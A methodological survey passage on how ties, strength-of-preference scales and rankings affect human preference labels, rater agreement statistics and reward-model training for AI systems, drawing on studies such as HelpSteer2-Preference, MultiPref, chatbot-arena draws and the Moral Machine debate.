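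Model judges that give scores need a threshold for ties too, because two scores are rarely identical. *ReFigBench* (2026) compares a model judge with people on how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. When people picked a winner, the judge had scored the same version higher 72.4% of the time. When ties counted as a third label, agreement was 51% to 53%, whether a tie meant identical scores or scores within two or five points of each other. Including ties affected agreement much more than the choice of threshold did.

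Some of the judge's smaller margins may have been noise. On the 306 judgements where its two scores differed by less than two points and people still picked a winner, it agreed with them 46.7% of the time, which is about chance.

### What a rater may mean by a tie

The Rao–Kupper model treats every tie as a difference too small to notice, but a rater may have other reasons for choosing "about the same". The necklace question from MultiPref can illustrate four of them:

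| Meaning | What the rater might think | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | "Either answer would help me choose." | Encourage both answers |
| Equally bad | "Neither asks who the gift is for." | Discourage both and collect better answers |
| Good in different ways | "One is thorough and the other is quick to read." | Find out which users want which |
| Unsure | "I don't know enough about jewellery to judge." | Ask somebody who does |

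Only the first two mean that the answers are similar in quality. An unsure rater may be comparing an excellent answer with a wrong one.

A follow-up comparison could help separate "equally good" from "good in different ways". If a rater thinks two answers are equal, a noticeable improvement to one should make it the winner. But if she can't decide between thoroughness and speed, fixing a clumsy sentence in the longer answer may leave her just as undecided.

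Some researchers offer separate labels for good and bad ties. In the comparison of reasoning paths, the three people chose "both are equally good" 23, 23 and 18 times, and "both are equally bad" 30, 18 and 30 times. The second person called the fewest ties because they chose "both are equally bad" less often than the others did.

Other studies merge the labels after raters have chosen them. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) counts "both good" and "both bad" as ties, along with any pair on which the two models received equal numbers of votes. A pair that raters disagreed about therefore gets the same label as one on which they had no preference.

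The rule for combining raters can change which AI model ranks higher. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so their "majority" label for those pairs depends on an arbitrary rule. Under a rule that puts A before a tie and a tie before B, the crowdworkers' and experts' rankings of six models ordered 4 of the 15 pairs of models differently (Kendall's tau = 0.467). Under the opposite rule, the rankings stayed the same. The labels favoured B by 1.78 to 1, so the two rules had unequal effects.

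### Draws in chatbot arenas

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The site then updates the models' ratings, often with Elo or a similar method. These methods treat a tie as evidence that the two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on 106,000 votes about text answers, 24,000 about search and 30,000 about images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each set were draws. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the questions behind 3,000 of the text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5.

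Draws were 1.37 times as likely for very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely for highly objective ones. If other questions end in a draw 35% of the time, very easy ones do so about 48% of the time. Two models asked for the capital of France will probably both be right, however much they differ on harder tasks.

Draws were about equally common across most gaps between the two models' ratings, and only 4% to 11% less likely among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

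Tang and colleagues also replayed the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. When they skipped the updates for draws, the predictions improved by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating method. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The gains are small (one method's accuracy on search votes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%), but if draws were good evidence of equal ability, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

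The link to difficulty is less certain, because it depends on one model's ratings of the questions. Only the very easiest questions stood out. Questions with difficulty ratings from 1 to 5 had no clear excess or shortage of draws.

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) finds, by contrast, that ties in arena data are concentrated among pairs of models that win about equally often. The disagreement may arise because the models in Lee's data differed more in strength, which would give closeness more room to affect the number of ties. In the median pair with at least 200 decisive votes, the stronger model won 82% of them.

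Lee discards ties when testing which of two models people prefer, because a tie doesn't favour either. But reporting only the decisive votes can make a preference look more widespread than it is. If 35% of votes are ties and a model wins 56% of the rest, only 36% of all votes favour it, while 29% favour its rival. By Lee's formula, detecting that lead with 90% probability takes about 731 decisive votes, or about 1,125 votes in total at the same rate of ties.

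### The Moral Machine exchange

A missing option can also hide a strong preference. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. They had no third option. The experiment collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). The results suggested that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status.

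Bigman and Gray (2020) objected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the format couldn't reveal a wish for equal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey. In the forced version, 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other version added an option to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it.

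Two people drawn at random from the first group would agree about 78% of the time, which suggests a shared preference for saving women, but almost nobody expressed that preference when they had an alternative. People can apparently share a leaning that decides a forced choice without wanting anyone to act on it.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who ran the Moral Machine, argued in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording made the equality option more attractive. The first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate wording would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups.

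Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%. But as Awad and colleagues pointed out, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The second study also used a different pool of participants, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

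Awad and colleagues then presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making their choices, 585,531 people had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, and could put a slider in the middle to treat both groups equally. Most still favoured saving younger people, larger groups, humans over animals, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For gender, fitness, and two other features that had mattered little in the choices, the middle was the most common position. The sliders clearly conflicted with the choices only on social status, where people had chosen to save high-status characters but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

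The sliders started at positions estimated from each person's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. More than 99% of these users moved at least one slider, though not necessarily all nine.

The two sides therefore agree that most people want cars to ignore gender, but they disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while the slider users leaned towards saving the young. How much gender seems to matter in a forced choice also depends on what else differs between the options. If the only difference between two victims is gender, even a slight preference decides every answer. In the Moral Machine, the number of victims, their ages and other features varied too, so a slight gender preference would rarely have decided the answer.

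A person who chooses "treat both equally" may care a great deal about the outcome, so the answer is not an ordinary tie. It is also ambiguous because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, ignoring personal features doesn't determine what the car should do. It could choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course. When they offered these rules separately, respondents found staying on course the most attractive. People who agreed on "equally" in the earlier survey might therefore have wanted the car to follow quite different rules.

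### Keeping ties in training data

Developers often discard ties before training a model. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a fixed set of criteria to compare answers to legal questions, and kept only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after removing ties.

Ties are awkward for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. If someone picks the winner of a tied pair arbitrarily, the direction of the update is also arbitrary. In versions of DPO based on the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, training on a tie brings the two answers' implied rewards closer together.

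Chen and colleagues compared these methods on translation and summarization. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened the results, but the two versions that model ties avoided this decline. Including ties also kept the trained model closer to the original one. The later conference version of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

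Chen and colleagues used model outputs that scored similarly as ties, rather than asking raters to call them. For translation, they used the two outputs with the closest automatic quality scores. For summarization, they used the pair that an earlier DPO model rated most similarly. The experiments therefore show the effect of including close pairs in training, but ties called by raters may also reflect uncertainty, or outputs that are each better in different ways.

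Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, tested another method based on the Rao–Kupper model. They trained two language models on 20,000 pairs, with ties making up between 0% and 30% of the data. A pair counted as tied if both answers had the same quality score in an existing dataset scored by GPT-4. The table gives the trained models' results on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

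| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but it did so even without ties in the data, so part of its advantage must come from something other than ties. Adding ties lowered Mistral's score under both methods. Llama did best with 20% ties, but lost that gain at 30%. The total stayed at 20,000 pairs, so every tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. Developers who keep ties they would otherwise discard might see better results.

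Guo and colleagues also used arena votes from people, 17% of which were ties. Including the ties raised TODO's accuracy at predicting the winner of other pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%, but lowered DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. These results are more relevant to human raters than the tests with artificial ties, but the differences are small.

These methods also need a tie threshold. Under Guo and colleagues' setting, equal answers tie 24% of the time, while Chen and colleagues assumed 50%. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which uses a Bradley–Terry model with ties to judge generated videos, sets $\nu$ at 5, which corresponds to 67% under the Rao–Kupper formula. The researchers picked these values instead of estimating them from how often raters call ties. The choice may not matter much for training, since Guo and colleagues found similar performance across a wide range of thresholds, but it means the trained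 models provide little evidence about real raters' thresholds.

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the boldest claim. It reports that labels from small AI models that could call ties led to better training results than forced choices from larger models or human experts. The method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", so the gain may come partly from that extra information. Better training results also don't show that the small models' labels were closer to people's preferences.

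Keeping ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026) used simulated preferences to train models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle environments, and compared dropping ties with treating them as an even split between the two options. The differences were small, inconsistent, and mostly within the margin of error. This result may not apply to people, because the simulated judge called a tie only when two errors were exactly equal, with no threshold for near-ties.

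### Neutral options for language models

The response options also affect results when researchers ask language models about their own preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then checked whether each model's ranking matched its choices in concrete dilemmas.

When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between the two varied widely across models. The match improved when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and those answers were left out of the ranking. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also offered neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they chose those answers so often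 that few decisive choices remained.

These results are evidence about language models, not people. The models gave neutral answers to the abstract questions between 48% and 100% of the time, and the causes may have little in common with what leads a human rater to give a neutral answer.

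## Asking how strongly one answer is preferred

A tie option only separates the weakest preferences from the rest, whereas a strength-of-preference scale sorts all preferences into bands by strength. A rater might choose "tie" when the difference they feel between two answers is below 0.5, "slightly better" from 0.5 to 1.5, and "much better" above that. Zhang and colleagues assume these cut-offs in one of their models, but real raters' cut-offs are unknown and probably vary.

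Each extra boundary on a scale is another point at which two raters can disagree. Suppose a scale has no tie option, and two raters both say "much better" when they perceive a lead above 1.5. They judge a pair in which A's true lead is 1.5, and their perceptions have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each picks A 93% of the time, so they name the same winner 88% of the time. But each says "A much better" only half the time, and they give the same label only 44% of the time, even though their tastes and cut-offs are identical.

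Here are invented labels from two raters on 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2: A much better | Rater 2: A slightly better | Rater 2: B slightly better | Rater 2: B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A much better | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 1: A slightly better | 9 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Rater 1: B slightly better | 1 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| Rater 1: B much better | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The raters give different labels on 54 pairs, but on 36 of those they differ only about the band. The agreement figure depends on how researchers read the scale:

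| Reading of the labels | What counts as a mismatch | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | Opposite winners | 0.64 |
| Four unordered labels | Any difference | 0.27 |
| Ordered scale with equal steps | Any difference, with a penalty that grows with distance | 0.69 |
| Ordered scale with a double step between A and B | The same, with a larger penalty for opposite winners | 0.71 |

The last two rows use quadratically weighted kappa. The step from −1 to 1 is double the others because the labels are numbered −2, −1, 1 and 2, omitting the 0 that would represent a tie.

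### Scores and strength labels from the same raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released preference-strength labels that Nvidia had collected alongside the ratings in HelpSteer2. Each rater saw a prompt with two answers and scored both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities. The rater then chose one of six labels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with "better" as the middle label on each side, and explained the choice in writing.

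Raters could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior". They could reject a pair only if both answers were too bad to compare. Three to five people judged most pairs.

The strength of preference closely matched the gap in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90 after the researchers combined the raters' labels. The gap was three or four points for 93.4% of strong preferences and one point for 58.0% of slight preferences.

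Bansal and colleagues found a much weaker match between scores and choices, with a kappa of only 0.11. But Nvidia's raters gave both labels in one sitting, so they could make their preference fit the scores they had just given. They also saw both answers while scoring, so the scores were partly comparative. Combining several people's labels then removed much of the noise. The 0.90 therefore doesn't show how well a score given to an answer seen on its own would predict a later choice.

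The two formats were also about equally useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on which answer won got 91.5, and one that also used strength got 92.7. The version with strength minimised

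$$-m\,\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair therefore counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

Using preference strength seems to have helped, but the gain is small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. Using the same information to require that the rewards differ by at least $m$ gave no gain over the plain model.

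### What dropping outlying labels does

Wang and colleagues cleaned the strength labels before training. For each pair of answers, they kept the three labels closest together, numbered from −3 to 3 with no zero. They dropped the pair if those three labels spanned more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the labels, rounded to a whole number, and dropped the pair if the result was zero. Agreement rose sharply:

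| Labels included | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| The three closest, without pairs that spanned more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that averaged zero | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues take the final figure, 0.878, as a sign of good reliability, and note that it is higher than the 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. But their rules remove every pair on which the raters disagree about the winner. If the three raters pick different winners, their labels span more than two points, and the first rule removes the pair, unless the labels are a mix of −1 and 1. Such a mix averages −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to zero, so the last rule removes it. The first rule never removes a pair on which all three raters prefer the same answer, because labels on the same side of zero never span more than two points. The 0.878 therefore measures how well raters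 agree on the band when they all agree on the winner.

The two rules removed roughly 30% of the pairs, so comparing the formats is fairer using the labels from before any filtering. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with every rater's labels included, which appears to refer to the gaps between scores. If so, agreement was still about 0.10 higher for strength labels.

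Filtering can even produce agreement when raters have no preference at all. Suppose each rater chooses −1 or 1 by tossing a coin. With three raters, all the labels match 25% of the time. With four, the three closest labels match 62.5% of the time, and with five they always do.

This makes another result hard to interpret. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, the combined labels favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences. Raters choosing at random could produce a similar figure, depending on how many pairs had a fourth or fifth rater. The instructions also told raters to pick the shorter answer if the two were otherwise equal, so some of these preferences may reflect that rule.

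The filter removes genuine disagreement in two ways. If three of five raters say answer 1 is much better and the other two say answer 2 is much better, it keeps only the three matching labels, and the pair then looks like one on which all five agreed. If four raters split evenly, it drops the whole pair. The filter treats a careless rater and a committed dissenter the same way, because both give labels far from the rest.

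The instructions made differences of taste especially likely to disappear from the averaged scores. They reserved "slightly better" for differences that were minor or "a matter of personal preference", so two raters with firm but opposite tastes would give −1 and 1, which average to zero. About 22% of answer pairs had an average of zero. Some of these were surely near-ties, but we can't tell from the labels how many.

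Dropping the highest and lowest labels for each item doesn't always lead to high agreement. *PRE* (2024), a paper on having language models review each other's work, did this with labels from five crowdworkers per item. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.298 for strength labels from −3 to 3, compared with 0.458 for ratings on a five-point scale. However, the workers gave strength labels only for pairs whose ratings had tied, which are the hardest pairs to agree on.

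### Pairs on which raters clearly oppose each other

Zhang and colleagues studied the disagreements that developers usually filter out. With help from the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they released every rater's individual labels. They found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

A pair counts as diverging even if only one of the opposing preferences is firm, such as when one rater finds A significantly better and another finds B slightly better. The researchers also identified a stricter group, in which each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. In the examples held back for testing, this group made up 74 of 500 pairs in MultiPref (15%) and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2 (12%). Such pairs are less than half as common as pairs that meet the broader definition.

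The shares for the two datasets are also hard to compare. MultiPref's raters stated their strength of preference directly, while Zhang and colleagues inferred it for HelpSteer2 from the gap between a rater's two scores. They treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Under this rule, a rater who only gives scores of 3 and 4 can never be counted as having a significant preference. The rule seems rough, since 42% of the slight preferences in the strength labels that Wang and colleagues released went with a gap other than one point.

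To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes in four groups. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
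| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise wrong answers | 14% | 24% |

The complexity group includes a request to explain Schrödinger's cat, where one answer assumes more knowledge of physics than the other. The example for aesthetic taste is a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". HelpSteer2's creators excluded unsafe prompts, which is partly why the dataset has no disagreements about safety and may also help explain its lower share of diverging pairs.

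Three of the researchers classified 50 more pairs from each dataset to check the scheme. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so assigning causes is partly a matter of judgement.

### What reward models do with contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley–Terry reward models on both datasets, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label. The table shows how probable the models thought it was, on average, that a rater would prefer the answer they scored higher:

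| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters had no preference | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters diverged, with firm preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

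On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs with high agreement. Training on every label made them less confident overall, but their confidence still differed little between the two kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident on contested pairs. A language model trained against these rewards would therefore learn one side's preference on contested pairs almost as strongly as it learns preferences that nearly everyone shares.

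Strength labels offer a way to tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. If A's lead has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 give

$$P(\text{A significantly better}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5-\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other labels follow in the same way.

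Suppose A and B are equally good on average, so $\mu = 0$. If $s = 0.5$, 68% of labels are ties and almost none are significant preferences. If $s = 2$, 20% are ties, 23% are significant preferences for A, and 23% are significant preferences for B. A forced choice would produce an even split in both cases. Strength labels can therefore distinguish a group with no real preference from one with strong opposing preferences, though $s$ does not separate lasting differences between raters from momentary noise.

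In practice, the improvement was modest. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one, a test on which guessing would score 0.5. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and 0.482. The new model predicted individual raters' choices as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 was better than both at identifying contested pairs, scoring 0.648.

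Model judges had the same problem as ordinary reward models. One judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed, about as often as on pairs with high agreement (73.1%), but on only 42.6% of pairs that most raters called ties.

This can penalise systems for reasonable policies. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model judge. In 21 of them, some systems complied with a request that others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In another six, a system asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred a different response in five of those cases. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

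### Comparing strength between people

The main objection to strength labels is that one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Suppose two raters have identical preferences, spread evenly from two points in A's favour to two points in B's. One says "much better" when the gap exceeds 0.5 points, and the other when it exceeds 1.5. They agree on the winner every time but give the same label on only half the pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.38.

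The difference matters most when researchers average labels. If two raters find A slightly better and a third finds B much better, their labels might be 1, 1 and −3. The average favours B, although most raters prefer A. That result may be right if the third rater cares far more about the outcome, but not if she just uses strong words freely. The separate ratings that Zhao and colleagues collected from painting experts suggest that people can differ greatly in how they use a scale.

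One remedy is to give raters examples of each level of preference. The instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference included two correct explanations of photosynthesis, one of which was "slightly better" because of its style, formatting and extra facts. In the example for "much better", the answer had to be a list in lower-case letters, but one response used capitals and got facts about respiration wrong. Raters were to choose "much better" whenever only one answer was correct.

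Such rules make labels easier to compare, but the labels then measure how serious a fault is instead of how much the rater cares about it. A rater who thinks a small factual error is harmless still has to call the other answer much better. Agreement before filtering was only moderate, and it is unclear how well the examples worked because Wang and colleagues had no group of raters without them.

Researchers could instead adjust for each rater's habits. If one rater says "much better" on 60% of pairs and another on 10%, the second rater's "much better" could count for more. Estimating these habits takes many labels per person. In HelpSteer2, raters judged about 75 examples each on average. For someone who says "much better" 20% of the time, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 29%. With MultiPref's average of 225, it would narrow to between 15% and 25%.

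But the adjustment assumes that raters differ only in how they use the words. If one rater has stronger preferences, perhaps because she relies on such answers for her work, the adjustment removes a real difference. Strength labels alone can't show whether raters differ in their preferences or only in how they use the words.

A more cautious approach uses strength only to set aside weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some support for this. When people repeated comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had said "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the "much better" labels to train and test their reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. With so few repeated comparisons, though, the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

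Weak preferences may also be more open to irrelevant influences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the combined labels favoured the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. Most of that gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second answer on 18.5% of pairs and the first on 14.8%. The order of the answers could have caused the gap, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

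Setting aside weak preferences avoids adding up different people's strength ratings, but the objection still partly applies. In the example of two raters with identical preferences, the one with the lower cut-off would keep 75% of her labels and the other only 25%. If their tastes differed, a reward model would train on three times as many labels from the first rater as from the second.

Asking for another judgement on a pair loses less information than discarding it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 people make forced choices between research reports and let them rate their confidence as low, medium or high. It used these ratings only to send low-confidence pairs back for new labels. Confidence is different from strength of preference, since a rater can be certain that one report is only slightly better.

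## Ranking several answers and picking the best and worst

A strength-of-preference scale collects more detail about one pair of answers, while a ranking covers more answers at once. A rater who puts four answers in the order A, B, C, D gives six pairwise labels: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. A ranking of $K$ answers without ties gives $K(K-1)/2$ labels, so nine answers give 36. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's raters rank between four and nine answers per prompt to collect comparisons faster.

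### Why six labels are not six judgements

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each answer appears in $K-1$ pairs, so the model could train on the same text eight times. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step and averaging over them. Averaging also stops long rankings from dominating, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

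Agreement figures also need careful interpretation, because one mistake can change several labels. If a rater ranking four answers misses an error in answer D and places it first instead of last, three of the six pairwise labels are reversed.

Suppose two raters each rank four answers at random. On average they agree on half of the six pairs, but that share varies between prompts as much as it would with about four independent comparisons. With nine answers, the 36 pairs are equivalent to about 14 independent comparisons. A confidence interval that treats every pair as independent is therefore too narrow, and should be about 1.2 times as wide for four answers and 1.6 times as wide for nine. Researchers can avoid the problem by treating each ranking, rather than each pair, as one observation.

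### Cycles

In separate comparisons, a rater can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranking of the three answers can't contain such a cycle, however unreliable the rater is. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a rater who tosses a coin each time produces a cycle 25% of the time. A rater who picks the better answer 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, produces one 16% of the time.

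Cycles don't have to come from carelessness. Suppose three answers differ on three qualities:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A rater who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. To rank the three answers, she has to give up one of these preferences, and which one she gives up may depend on which answer she read first. Because a ranking can't contain a cycle, the lack of cycles in ranked data is no evidence that raters judge on a single consistent scale. To test this, researchers have to ask about at least some of the pairs separately.

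Rankings may still be more repeatable than other formats for other reasons. In *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states*, 211 people ranked health states and valued each one with a time trade-off, which asks how many years of life someone would give up to be healthy. When they repeated both tasks, the median reliability was 0.93 for the rankings and 0.84 for the ranks implied by the trade-offs. Neither set of ranks can contain a cycle, so the lack of cycles doesn't explain the gap.

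Researchers sometimes use transitivity to fill in pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B and B beats C, they infer that A beats C. An article in the market-research magazine Quirk's shows that these inferences can misrepresent the sample's preferences. For one pair of items, 61% of the inferences favoured the first item, but only 48% of the sample preferred it according to their full rankings. The inference was possible for fewer than half of the respondents, and those respondents weren't typical of the rest.

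### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. With strengths $\lambda = e^{r}$ as before, the probability of one order of three answers is

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\lambda_C} \times \frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_B+\lambda_C}$$

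If the strengths of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1, the rater puts A first with probability 4/7 and then prefers B to C with probability 2/3, so this order has a probability of 38%. The others follow in the same way:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 38.1% |
| B, A, C | 22.9% |
| A, C, B | 19.0% |
| C, A, B | 9.5% |
| B, C, A | 5.7% |
| C, B, A | 4.8% |

A ranks above B in 66.7% of rankings, as Bradley–Terry predicts for strengths of 4 and 2. But if a researcher treats the three pairs as independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, the order A, B, C has a probability of only 35.6%, and cycles, which cannot occur in a ranking, have a total probability of 17.8%.

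The model assumes that the same strengths apply at every stage of the ranking. Economists, who call it the rank-ordered logit, have often found that the estimated differences between options shrink as they include lower ranks. The usual explanation is that people take less care over options they like less. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, show that this can happen even when people rank every option by one consistent set of felt values.

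In one example, the best of three options has a true lead of 2.22 over the worst, and the noise in people's felt values is uniform instead of following the distribution the model assumes. The estimated lead is 2.21 from first choices alone but 1.85 from full rankings. So a lower estimate from full rankings doesn't prove that raters became careless towards the bottom of the list.

The model also assumes that the relative chances of two answers being picked don't depend on which other answers are available. This fails when raters have different tastes. Suppose 60% of raters like informative answers and 40% like concise ones, and they pick the best of three informative answers and one concise answer. If the first group splits evenly, each informative answer gets 20% of the picks, while the concise one gets 40%. The fitted model gives the concise answer twice the strength of any other, although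 it would lose every direct comparison by 60 to 40.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) found this kind of error in a reward model trained on simulated raters of these two types. Most of these raters favoured GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. The reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time when trained on pairs, but when trained on choices among four answers, it did worse than guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. In the 60–40 example, converting full rankings into pairs would avoid the error, because 60% of the rankings put each informative answer above the concise one.

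### The top, the bottom and the middle

Raters usually agree more about which answers belong at the top and bottom of a list than about the order in the middle. One reason is that the best and worst answers tend to be further in quality from their neighbours. If the quality of seven answers follows a bell curve, the average gap between the best and the second best is about 1.7 times the gap between the fourth and either of its neighbours.

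Another reason is that an item in first place can only move down, while one in the middle can move either way. If a rater knows the right order of four answers but always swaps one neighbouring pair, chosen uniformly at random, the first answer keeps its place two thirds of the time and the second only one third.

Hollingworth noticed this problem early in the twentieth century, in *Some Characteristics of Judgments of Evaluation*. He gathered studies in which people ranked postcards, jokes, handwriting and other material, and found that ranks varied less at the top and bottom of the list. But an item's rank typically varied by about a fifth of the list's length, and he thought that was enough to produce the pattern simply because items at the ends can move in only one direction. Random ranking would give about a quarter, so people in these studies agreed only weakly.

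The pattern also depends on the items. Hollingworth cites the psychologist James Cattell's ranking of chemists by merit, in which the differences in the top tenth were about eight times as large as those in the middle and twelve times as large as those near the bottom. A list like that gets harder to order toward the bottom. AI answers might be hardest to order at the top if most are good, or at the bottom if several fail in similar ways.

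Scores on a fixed scale have the same arithmetic problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.87 if the average score is 4.8, but it can reach 2 if the average is 3. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that model judges disagreed most in the middle of the score range, and presents this as evidence that its scoring criteria measure something real. This is weak evidence because the limits of the scale tend to produce the same pattern in any set of scores.

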